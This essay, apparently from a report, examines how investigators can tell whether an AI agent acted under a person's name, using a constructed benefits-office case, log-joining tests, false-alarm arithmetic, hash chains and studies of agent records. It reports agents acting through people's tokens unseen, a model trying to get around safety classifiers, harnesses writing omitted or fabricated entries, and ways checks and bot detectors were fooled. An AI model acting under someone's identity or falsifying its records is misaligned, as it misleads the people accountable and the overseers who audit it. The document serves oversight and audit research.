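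If the 1,000 respondents were a simple random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of only about three percentage points. But a larger sample can't correct for events that respondents don't know about. If an agent used someone's stored token without their knowledge, that person would answer that it had never happened. Managers have a similar problem, because they report what they believe their systems record, and most will have had no reason to check.

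### Why the true rate is unknown

AI decisions recorded under a person's name are hard to count because people have no reason to check entries that look normal. If an agent approves case 4471 through Reyes's account and the approval is reasonable, the applicant gets the money and the entry looks like all the others from that day. To count such cases, someone would have to compare ordinary entries with a second record.

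The public cases are therefore a poor sample. Meta's became known after data was exposed and Amazon's after an outage, while Anthropic had asked its staff to look for odd behaviour in a model it was testing. People who are wrongly blamed because of a record may eventually expose the error, as British sub-postmasters did with the Post Office's Horizon accounting system. Journalists may uncover sign-offs given with little thought, as they reported of doctors at the insurer Cigna. Both usually happen only when the consequences are serious enough for someone to complain. If an AI made sound decisions under a person's name and nobody noticed, the case would hardly appear in any of these sources, so such cases could be rare or routine.

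Monitoring of the kind Anthropic does is better evidence, because it can find incidents that haven't caused harm. But estimating the total number of incidents also requires knowing the share of all actions the monitor sees (s) and the share of incidents it recognises among them (r). If it finds k real incidents, the estimated total is k / (s × r). For example, if a monitor finds six incidents in a random 10% of actions, the estimate is 60 if it recognises every incident it sees and 120 if it recognises half. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives the share of actions sampled, but not the number of incidents or the share its monitor would miss.

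Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and one task can involve many. If a task took 200 completions and incidents occurred independently at a rate of exactly 0.01%, about 2% of tasks would contain at least one. Incidents probably cluster, since a blocked agent may try several times, which would lower the share of tasks affected.

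More importantly, the figure covers attempts to get past a restriction, and most of the ways a log can become misleading involve no restriction. An agent that writes in Slack through a connection its user set up is doing what the software allows, so a monitor for circumvention would not flag it. Most of the attempts the monitor does flag, such as trying to reach a blocked website, would not put anyone's name on a record.

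Any estimate also depends on what counts as a case. If a case only requires that the author field name someone other than whoever did the work, the code that GitHub credited to kody-w counts, and some products, such as Claude Code's routines, misattribute messages by design. A stricter definition would also require that the person was unaware. That would exclude the kody-w code, and counting cases would require finding out what the owner knew at the time of each message, which neither the surveys nor the monitoring figures record.

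## What in the logs would reveal it?

The case system's log alone can't show whether an agent approved case 4471. But other systems also handled the request, and some recorded what Reyes was doing at the time. An investigator can compare these records and look for inconsistencies, such as an approval that arrived while Reyes's laptop was asleep.

Five records are useful for this. The identity provider logs when Reyes signed in and which tokens it issued for the account. The case system logs actions such as approvals. Reyes's laptop may keep a process log, which lists each program that started and which program launched it. A gateway, a server that an organisation's network traffic passes through, can log which machine contacted which service. The fifth, the harness's history, is the most detailed, but the agent's own software writes it, and it may contain omissions or errors.

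The benefits office may not hold all five. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several companies supply parts of a system, there may be no single party with the complete trace. People also copy agents' output into emails and reports, which usually removes the details of how the agent produced it.

### The fields that join the records

Two logs are easiest to compare when both contain the same identifier. Six fields do most of this work.

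| Field | What it connects | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Token ID | An action in the case system to the identity provider's record of issuing the token | Which of the account's tokens came with the action |
| Client ID | A token to the program that received it | Whether a browser or a connector held the token |
| Session ID | An action to the sign-in that began the session | Which sign-in, if any, lies behind the action |
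| Host | A request to the machine that sent it | Which device's process log to examine |
| Process ancestry | A program to the program that started it | Whether a command came from an agent or from the person's own terminal |
| Correlation ID | One tool call to the resulting entries in other logs | Which tool call led to which action |

The client ID does the most to separate a person from an agent. An authorization server gives each program that requests tokens its own client ID, so this field usually shows whether Reyes's browser or a connector received a particular token. The case system's log also has to contain the token's ID, or the investigator can't tell which of Reyes's tokens came with the approval. (The log should not contain the token itself, which any reader could then use.)

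Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time. This may work for a single approval when there is little other activity, but not when several programs are busy at once. *Soei* (2026), which covers several coding agents working on the same project, reports that timing alone could not establish which session had produced a given version of a file.

Nian and colleagues consider rules that software could check, such as "a person must approve each payment". They prove that if one of the fields needed for the check is missing from the log at every relevant step, nobody can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events are logged. The result is "undecidable", which is different from finding no violation. If the office's rule is that only people may approve cases, the office can't show that it complied using a log that has no field for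 the program that sent the request.

Developers can log the necessary fields if they plan for them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry for a single tool call, with the session, the user, the model, the step in the agent's plan and the token that authorised the call. An investigator could search such entries for every call that used a given token. For work that one agent hands to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the IDs of the whole workflow, the current task and the task that requested it. With those IDs, an investigator could trace a fork's approval back to the agent that Reyes started. Both are proposed designs and don't show that many organisations keep such logs.

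According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), GitHub's audit log can mark an actor as an AI agent and give the ID of the agent session behind an event. The marker presumably works only when GitHub can tell that an agent is involved, which it may not be able to do if the agent uses a person's access token. An identifier can also be too coarse to distinguish two programs in the same run. *Where Accountability Lives* gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose identity tokens for cloud agents identify the run but not the process within it.

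A log may also expire before anyone checks it. GitHub's enterprise cloud service keeps Git events in its audit log for only seven days, so someone who questions a code change a month later would have to use other records. Git's own history would not help much. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that this history doesn't show which model an agent used or which tools it called.

### Five tests and their innocent explanations

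The first thing to look for is an action with no matching sign-in. If Reyes's last recorded sign-in was on Monday morning and the approval arrived on Tuesday, Reyes's access seems to have stayed active in between. This often has a harmless explanation, such as a phone app that stays signed in for weeks or a gap in the identity provider's log. The test is much stronger if the investigator knows how long a session can last. If the case system ends every browser session after 12 hours, an approval 27 hours after the last sign-in can't have come from that session and probably relied on a longer-lived token. But the test would miss an agent using a browser session that Reyes had started the same morning.

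A token issued to a connector is more direct evidence, because its client ID identifies the software that sent the request. It doesn't show who made the decision. Many workplace tools let people approve requests from a chat message or phone notification, and the approval then goes through a connector even though a person read the case and pressed the button. The client ID is nearly conclusive about which software acted if only an agent uses the connector, but it only narrows the possibilities if people use it too, so the investigator needs to know what the connector is for.

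Activity logged while the person was away or busy elsewhere can be persuasive evidence that an agent used their credential. A locked screen, a record of annual leave, or a badge that opened a door in another building might show this, but each can mislead. Calendars go out of date, people work from their phones on leave, and a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another location) can make someone at home appear to be abroad. The case system may also log an approval when it finishes processing it, several minutes after Reyes clicked and left for lunch. A locked screen is better evidence than a calendar entry because it shows the state of the device at that moment. Door records are harder to justify, since the office would have to track all its staff to catch a few agents.

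The case system's log alone makes it easy to spot decisions recorded faster than a person could make them, since nobody can read a benefits case in two seconds. However, someone who reads 50 cases over a morning and then presses "approve all" will also produce 50 entries within a second or two, as can a conventional script. A fast pace therefore shows that nobody considered each case between entries, but not whether someone had considered them earlier. The test also misses an agent that works slowly because its model takes time to respond or someone has limited its speed.

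For the last test, an investigator can use the process log to trace the command that sent the approval back through its parent processes and see whether they lead to an agent. A person's own commands can also lead to an agent, for example when a developer types into a terminal inside the same code editor that runs the agent.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding agents that an organisation doesn't know about, describes how easily this kind of test gives wrong results. Installing a software package can look like an agent at work, because both involve downloading files over an encrypted connection and running commands. Commercial agents often run inside legitimate programs such as the editor VS Code, whose digital signature identifies the publisher but not what the program is doing. A working agent can also be a few dozen lines of code that run for seconds, so a check every few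 minutes will probably miss it. Analysing encrypted traffic at the gateway may not help either, because it gives only a probability that an agent was active and doesn't identify a process or a user.

Process ancestry also fails when an agent arranges for something to happen later. If an agent writes a script that the job scheduler runs at midnight, the script's parent process is the scheduler, and the chain never reaches the agent. *AgentSight* (2025) monitors both an agent's exchanges with its model and the agent's actions on the computer, but *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that *AgentSight* can't connect the two in cases like this. The tool it presents labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to the processes, files and network connections that the exchange affects. The script would carry the label, and so would the process that runs it at midnight.

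Bao and colleagues report an average slowdown below 8% and case studies in which the labels linked a delayed attack to the exchange that caused it. Case studies can't show how often a label is wrong. If Reyes edited and ran a script that an agent had created, the label might also attach to Reyes's work. The office would also have to install the tool before the event, and the tool could not record what a connector did on another company's servers.

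### A constructed example: 212 approvals in six minutes

In an invented example, the case system logs 212 approvals by dreyes between 12:10 and 12:16 on a Tuesday in August, an average of one every 1.7 seconds. They include the approval of case 4471 at 12:14:07. The identity provider shows that Reyes last signed in at 8:41 on Monday, and the case system ends browser sessions after 12 hours.

These facts fail two of the tests, but both failures could have innocent explanations. Reyes might have reviewed the cases on Monday and queued the approvals in an app that stays signed in. The investigator looks up the token. All 212 entries contain the same token ID, and the identity provider's log shows that the token was issued at 12:09:50 on Tuesday to a client called "case-connector". The connector obtained it with a refresh token, under a grant that Reyes had approved in March.

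The gateway's log supports this, with 212 requests from the server that runs the connector and none from Reyes's laptop. The laptop's log shows that its screen was locked from 12:04 until 12:41. Its process log contains nothing relevant, as expected if the agent ran elsewhere.

The investigator now knows that a connector sent the approvals with a token in Reyes's name, but not whether Reyes chose the cases. The connector might have submitted a list that Reyes prepared on Monday. Of the five records, only the harness's history can be used to check this. It shows that a run began at 12:09, when a colleague uploaded a file of new cases. The agent's standing instruction, which Reyes wrote in March, was to "clear the simple ones". The model then made 212 separate calls to approve cases. Each call has a correlation ID that also appears in the gateway's log, and the call for case 4471 matches the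 request that arrived at 12:14:07.

The colleague uploaded the cases on Tuesday, after Reyes's last sign-in, so Reyes probably hadn't seen them. Most likely, Reyes gave the agent a general instruction and the agent decided which cases were simple. The logs can't show whether Reyes expected the agent to approve cases or only to sort them.

The conclusion depends on nearly every join between the logs. If the case system hadn't logged the token ID, the investigator would know that a connector had received a token just before the approvals began, but not that the approvals used it. If the identity provider hadn't logged the client ID, the token could have belonged to a phone app. If the harness had kept no history, the investigator could say which software sent the approvals but not what had selected the cases. A missing correlation ID would matter less here, because the case number appears in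 both logs and could link them instead. If the case system had recorded 212 approvals but the harness's history contained only 209 tool calls, the other three approvals would need a separate explanation.

### Telling agents from people by their behaviour

When an agent uses a web page as a person would, there may be no connector to find. Three studies from 2026 tested whether behaviour on the page can reveal the agent instead. All three found clear differences between agents and people, but mostly in data that an ordinary audit log doesn't contain. They report their results as F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught. A perfect score is 1.

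In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven browsing agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. A script in the page recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved there continuously. Some agents pasted text or filled in fields without pressing any keys, and those that typed left an average of about 10 milliseconds or less between keys. A classifier that used this behaviour to tell apart the seven agents and the students scored above 0.999.

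The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task it hadn't seen in training. Some of that drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which would matter less to Reyes than confusing an agent with a person. Adding browser details, such as fonts and screen size, raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. But most agents running on a local computer had that computer's details, so an agent on Reyes's laptop could look much like Reyes's own browser. The study did not test this, because the students and the agents used different machines.

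Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. The tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it had probably identified itself.

Software that looks for bots can mistake agents for people. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four classifiers to separate people from conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth detected every agent session, but it relied on features that Choudhary and colleagues consider coincidental. When they added agents as a third category, their classifiers made no errors on agents in 30 runs. This held even when the agents replayed mouse movements recorded from real people.

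Choudhary and colleagues could remove the measures of pauses without missing any agents, although they had expected agents to reveal themselves by pausing while the model worked out what to do next. The useful signals came from Playwright, the software the agent used to control the browser. It produced few mouse movements, and its clicks all lasted nearly the same time. An agent that moves the mouse through the operating system might not leave the same signs, and the study didn't test one. The human recordings also came from people solving CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), while the agents did a range of other tasks, so the classifiers could have learned to recognise the task instead of the agent. This is less likely because removing features linked to typing and scrolling did not change the result for agents.

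*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of what a server's log could contribute, because it scored each kind of data separately. The study had six agents and 30 people visit the same test site, and also collected visits from three conventional web crawlers. Mouse and keyboard behaviour identified the people with a score of 1.000. Headers, the descriptive lines a browser sends with each request, scored 0.952. The headers of four of the six agents named a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window. Request timing scored only 0.542 for people, lower than for any agent or crawler.

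That last result suggests that the pace test works only in extreme cases, such as 212 approvals in six minutes. An agent that handles cases at an ordinary speed could easily pass for a person in a log of only names and times. Saving the headers would help more and takes little effort. Recording everyone's mouse movements would help most, but the office would have to monitor its staff closely.

Behaviour is weaker evidence when someone wants to hide an agent, because *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) shows that the classifier Wang and colleagues released can misclassify automated sessions as human.

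A test can get a perfect score with few participants and still have a significant error rate. If a test wrongly flagged 5% of people, a sample of 30 would produce no false alarms about one time in five. That error rate would make the test almost useless on its own in a large log.

### Most alarms may be false

Suppose the benefits office makes 100,000 decisions in a year and its log records 100 of them under the wrong name. A test that catches 90% of the misattributed decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 of the 100, along with 999 of the 99,900 decisions that people really made. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, would be correct.

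The test is reasonably accurate. For comparison, Nian and colleagues report that a filter for dangerous tool calls wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But correctly attributed decisions outnumber misattributed ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. In general, if *p* is the share of decisions that are misattributed, *t* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With 1,000 misattributed decisions instead of 100, 48% of alarms would be correct. With only 10, fewer than 1% would be. Nobody knows the true rate of misattribution, so an office can't tell in advance how far to trust an alarm.

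Checking each alarm with a second test can greatly reduce false alarms. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 81 of the 90 correct alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones. Then 89% of the confirmed alarms are correct, but the office misses 19 misattributed decisions instead of 10. The gain shrinks quickly if the tests tend to make the same mistakes.

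| How the office uses the tests | Misattributed decisions flagged, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two independent tests, both must flag | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Both must flag, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81 | about 500 | 14% |
| Two independent tests, either may flag | 99 | about 1,988 | 5% |

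The third row is probably closer to real life than the second. A caseworker who reviews cases on paper and then presses "approve all" from a phone may fail the sign-in, connector and pace tests for the same innocent reason. A wrong clock can distort every comparison that depends on time. Several tests can also miss the same case. An agent that works at a moderate speed in Reyes's own browser, while Reyes sits at the desk reading email, would pass the sign-in, connector, absence and pace tests.

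An office can reduce the problem by investigating decisions in groups. The 212 approvals in the example share one token, so they need only one investigation. The office can also rely more on identifiers than on behaviour. If only an agent uses a particular connector, very few of the actions sent with its tokens will be a person's, so the false-alarm rate should be far below 1%. Pace and mouse movements are more useful for deciding where to look when no such identifier exists.

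### Asking the person

The simplest test is for the office to regularly send each person a list of the decisions recorded under their name and ask whether any aren't theirs. This requires none of these joins. Reyes's memory is also closer to an independent check than another log would be, because a wrong clock or a lost file doesn't affect it.

Reyes might make 300 decisions in a week and would not remember most of them, and someone who has to confirm a list of 300 decisions will probably skim it. The office should therefore summarize the list by grouping decisions by time and by the program that sent them, with unusual groups first. Reyes doesn't need to remember case 4471 to notice that "212 approvals, Tuesday 12:10 to 12:16, sent by case-connector" is wrong, especially since Reyes was at lunch at that time.

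If the agent can read and send Reyes's email, it could file the notice away or even answer it, so the notice should go through a channel that the agent's credentials don't reach. Replying should require a fresh sign-in. When someone has left the organisation, the list should go to their former manager, because old connections may still be used to act under that person's name.

The office can measure how well people check their lists. It could tell staff that the lists will sometimes include a few decisions made by colleagues, and then count how many of these planted entries staff report. If they catch 60% of them and also report 30 decisions that really were misattributed, the true number is roughly 30 / 0.6, or 50. Anthropic's monitoring figures lack this catch rate, the share of incidents that the check recognises. The estimate of 50 is probably too low, because an agent working on Reyes's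 own cases makes decisions that look more familiar to Reyes than a colleague's would, so they are harder to spot.

Someone replying to the notice may forget a decision they made or deny one they regret, so the office should check each denial against the token and the client ID. The notice also can't reveal an approval that Reyes gave without reading the case, because Reyes would recognise the entry and confirm it.

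## Can the log itself be trusted?

The investigation of the 212 approvals worked because every log it used was accurate. In a real dispute, an administrator might have edited an entry, or the harness might have left out a tool call or recorded one that never happened. Cryptography can expose many edits made later, but it can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. It therefore can't correct the entry for case 4471, which has named Reyes since the approval arrived.

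To find errors of that kind, an investigator needs a second record of the same actions, kept by a party outside the agent's control. But that record can contain the same error if it identifies people by the same credential.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint.

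Suppose the case system chains three of Reyes's approvals. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | What the software hashes | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:14:05, dreyes approved case 4470 | The text of entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 12:14:07, dreyes approved case 4471 | The text of entry 2 and 7c1e | b29a |
| 3 | 12:14:09, dreyes approved case 4472 | The text of entry 3 and b29a | 40d3 |

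If an administrator later replaces "dreyes" with "mlopez" in entry 2, an auditor who recomputes that entry's fingerprint will get, say, 915f instead of b29a. The administrator could replace the stored b29a with 915f, but then entry 3's fingerprint would no longer match, because it depended on b29a.

The administrator can recompute entry 3 as well. The hash function is public and takes a fraction of a second to run, so anyone who can write to the whole log can produce a new chain that verifies. Signing the entries with a private key helps only if the administrator can't use the key, but the system that writes the log normally needs access to it.

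The office can deal with this by sending checkpoints, which are copies of the latest fingerprint, to someone outside its control, such as an external auditor. If the auditor received 40d3 at 12:15, a rewritten chain that ends in 0e77 won't match. The checkpoint would also reveal the deletion of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that still verifies. But a checkpoint protects only the entries before it. If the office sends one every midnight, an administrator has almost twelve hours to rewrite the record of what happened at 12:14.

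More frequent checkpoints shorten that period, but they don't help with an entry that was missing or false from the start. If the case system never writes an entry for case 4471, the chain goes straight from case 4470 to case 4472 and still verifies. It also verifies if the system writes "dreyes" for a decision that an agent made, and it then makes the misleading name harder to correct. Gaps like this occur in widely used products. In 2025, Microsoft fixed a fault that could leave a file's name out of the audit entry when its assistant Copilot summarised the file, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

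Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of agents' records on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, and signed. The scale measures protection against later changes, so a log could reach the top level even if every entry had the wrong name. Reaching that level need not add much delay. They report that a filter for dangerous tool calls, which also wrote signed and chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

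To verify a chain, an auditor has to recompute every link, which is slow for a long log. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log of agents' actions that arranges the fingerprints in a tree instead. With 10,000 entries, the operator can prove that the log contains a particular entry by supplying 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total. A second short proof shows that today's log adds to yesterday's without changing the earlier entries. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop the software, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. To detect this, an auditor would again have to compare the tree's top fingerprint with a copy that someone else holds.

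### Transparency services

A transparency service is an organised way to keep such copies. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a proposed internet standard, defines one. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to the service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log, and returns a receipt that anyone with the service's public key can verify offline. The benefits office could register its latest fingerprint every few minutes and keep the receipts.

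The service could also cheat by showing the office's auditor a log that contains 40d3 and Reyes's lawyer one that contains 0e77. The standard's term for this is equivocation, and auditors can expose it by comparing the proofs they receive.

Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation. A notary's stamp is good evidence that a document existed on a certain date, but not that its contents are true. Likewise, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", they write, although it makes it harder for those issuers to hide what they stated. The service may be unable to read a statement, because the issuer can encrypt it. The standard covers only software supply chains, so using it for agents' actions would be a new application, though the format accepts any content.

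### Records that only the harness writes

The harness's history was the only record that connected the 212 approvals to an agent's decisions, and only the harness wrote to it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check such a record. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what it did.

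They first audited sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, at fixed versions of their source code. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Thirteen had no append-only log, and in the other three, that same software wrote the log.

A language model carried out the audit and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no such record in any framework. Two people re-judged 33 verdicts and agreed with 26, one short of the standard the study had set in advance. Their sample didn't include the finding about outside records, so that finding depends on two models' reading of the code. The audit left out frameworks without public source code, such as Claude Code, and covered only what each framework does by itself. An organisation that sends its agents' traffic through a gateway has a second record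 even if the framework doesn't provide one.

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. The number of runs matters little, because the result follows from how a hash chain works, but the demonstration is useful for anyone who has been offered a "tamper-proof" log as proof of what an agent did.

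Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model to send a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections like this affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, but an investigator could not tell from the record that the agent had attempted them. Of 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

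A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. They used only changes that left a strong model unable to pick the altered version more often than chance when it saw both versions side by side. Three models and a panel of people then judged individual records.

| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Clean records judged altered |
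|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did best, though it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more of the altered records, but it also suspected two in five of the clean ones. A more capable model might notice more rewritten or added items, but it would be less likely to catch a well-made omission, since the shorter record can be perfectly consistent. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude could hardly tell the difference. It doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 faithful ones for which it gave a usable answer.

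Given the record, the same models named the fault that the agent was meant to fix in 74% to 91% of runs. They were much worse at judging the evidence for their answers. They overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words. An investigator who gives the harness's history to a model may therefore get a plausible account of the 212 approvals, along with too much confidence that the records confirm it.

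### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues next gave the auditor a second record. Any harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so they placed a ledger at both points. It logged every request to the model, every reply, every process started and every file changed. The harness could not write to this ledger. One check then looked for omissions, meaning items in the ledger that were missing from the harness's record. Another looked for fabrications or rewrites, meaning items in the harness's record that had no counterpart in the ledger.

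In the most convincing test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before collecting 84 runs with GPT-5.5. The two checks found 64 of 66 alterations, and the fabrication check raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The omission check flagged 15 of those records, but for tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. In later runs with two more harnesses under the same rules, the checks found 52 of 56 alterations and reported no fabrications in 56 clean records. If the 140 clean records were independent, zero false alarms on fabrication would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

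The checks need well-prepared rules to avoid false alarms. In an earlier test on previously unseen records, they found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals, because the rules did not yet allow for all the text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. After Dai and colleagues read the records and extended the list of exceptions, only one clean record was still flagged. An office that adopted such a check would probably have to make similar adjustments for each agent it uses.

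Someone who knows the rules can look for gaps in them. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false items that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A one-line change that let each ledger item support only one item in the record stopped all 50 attempts in a second round.

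The harness might also give the model false information. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed the output of any failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The half of the ledger covering the model's traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record, but the other half contained the operating system's report that the test process had ended in failure. The checks detected the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed, and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

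These results come from five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, in a sandbox that one research team controlled. The ledger is also incomplete. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, and for that output the ledger records only whether the process succeeded or failed.

The more serious limitation for Reyes is that the fabrication check doesn't read the user's prompts, because nobody outside the harness sees what a person types. One of the fabrications it missed was in a prompt. If a harness falsely added "approve case 4471" to its history as an instruction from Reyes, the ledger would contain nothing to check it against. The ledger would be more useful for checking what the agent's model requested. If the model had requested the approval, the ledger would contain that request even if the harness had left it out of its history.

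### When records can support a claim

Dai and colleagues measured how well a second record works. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves, under stated assumptions, that certain claims can't be confirmed without a second record. In its example, a firm whose agent emails documents says that "a person approves every external email", which is too vague to check. An auditor first needs to know which policy the emails had to follow, which emails and dates the claim covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and how to reach a verdict from them.

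The precise version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 was covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. For the claim to hold, a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email left, and the grant must have named the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The auditor can check the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

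In the central result, two possible histories leave the same records. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, both with valid grants. In one history, the agent sent only those two. In the other, it also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second.

An auditor who follows a fixed rule and reads only the agent's log must give the same verdict in both histories, because the log is the same. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never yields a wrong verdict must yield "undecidable".

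The argument applies whenever the records would be the same whether the firm's claim was true or false. From this, *Auditable Claims* derives conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can support the claim. The evidence must rule out unrecorded emails, which the agent's log alone can't do. Independent records must also show that a person approved each email, including the details that matter. If the grant log left out the attachment, for example, it would be the same whether the person had approved that document or a different one.

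Both requirements still apply when the seal is valid. An email that never entered the agent's log changes none of the log's fingerprints, signatures or outside checkpoints. These conditions are necessary, but a firm could meet them and still lack enough evidence.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One email from the agent is enough if the grant log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant for that email. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every email sent in March, including evidence that the list of emails is complete.

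*Auditable Claims* works through five states of the evidence, using records constructed for teaching rather than produced by running an agent. The case therefore shows how the method works but doesn't test how well auditors would apply it.

| State | What the auditor has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step but let it email any address | Undecidable, because settings don't record what the agent sent |
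| B | A grant that the user Alvarez's account approved at 10:02:11, a matching entry in the agent's log, and a matching delivery at 10:02:15 | This email met the policy |
| C | A delivery and a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke the policy, which contradicts the claim |
| D | An email with no grant reference or correlation ID, and a grant log that lost the relevant hour in a storage migration | Undecidable for this email |
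| E | Four deliveries from the agent's account, but only three entries in the agent's signed log, which verifies | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In State C, someone apparently clicked to confirm the email, but the policy requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own window doesn't create one. In State D, the grant may have existed and disappeared with the lost log, so the auditor shouldn't report a violation but should report the lost log as a separate failure. State B is good evidence about one email, but the whole claim would still need a match for every other delivery in March.

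### The fourth email

The fourth email in State E comes closest to Reyes's problem. The gateway's log shows that an email with an attachment left the firm from the agent's account, but the authorization server has no matching grant. The agent may have sent the email by a route that the agent's log doesn't cover, that log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

If the agent sent the email, it broke the policy, which doesn't apply to emails sent by a person. The time, recipient, attachment and missing grant would be the same either way, so the auditor can't reach a verdict. More detail about the email itself wouldn't help. The auditor needs to know who used the account, and the account name doesn't show that when more than one party has access.

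Case 4471 is the reverse, since the account belongs to a person and an agent may have used it. *Auditable Claims* suggests that the gateway record which client program sent each email. Like a token's client ID, this record would distinguish the person from the agent only if they always used different programs.

The firm could avoid the question by extending its policy to every email from the agent's account, regardless of who sends it. If the grant log was complete, the missing grant would then be a violation. This might be a sensible rule for a firm that mainly wants to control which documents are sent outside it. But the rule would not establish who sent the fourth email, and anyone accused of sending it would need to know that.

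### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the second writer is honest and accurate, and that the agent's side can't change the second writer's records. *Auditable Claims* counts a gateway or authorization server as independent if another team runs it. But in a small benefits office, one administrator might have access to the gateway, the identity provider and the case system. An agent that inherited that administrator's credential would have the same access, so it could change the records used to check its actions.

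A company outside the office can provide a better safeguard by keeping a separate copy of the records. In Dai and colleagues' 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the model's provider had stored its own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. This is good evidence that nobody had altered that part of the ledger. A match would be less useful where one company supplies both the model and the software that runs the agent, as Anthropic does for Claude Code's routines, because the provider's copy and the harness's history would then come from the same company.

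The second record can support a claim about every action only if no action can bypass it. Dai and colleagues enforced this by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging ledger's proxy, and no other connection succeeded in the 84 runs. An ordinary office would find this hard to copy, because employees work from phones and connectors may run on another company's servers. Approvals, however, already have to go through the case system, because a request that never reaches it doesn't approve anything. The system's list of approvals could therefore be complete even though the names on it are unreliable.

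Another assumption of the model is that the agent's side may leave actions out of its log but never adds actions the agent didn't take. This assumption can fail, since Dai and colleagues made a harness add such false entries. State C depends on it, because the gateway shows that an email left but only the agent's log establishes that the agent sent it. A false entry seems unlikely in that state, since it would incriminate the agent. There would be more motive for one in a case like Reyes's, where logging an instruction the person never gave would help to clear whoever runs the agent.

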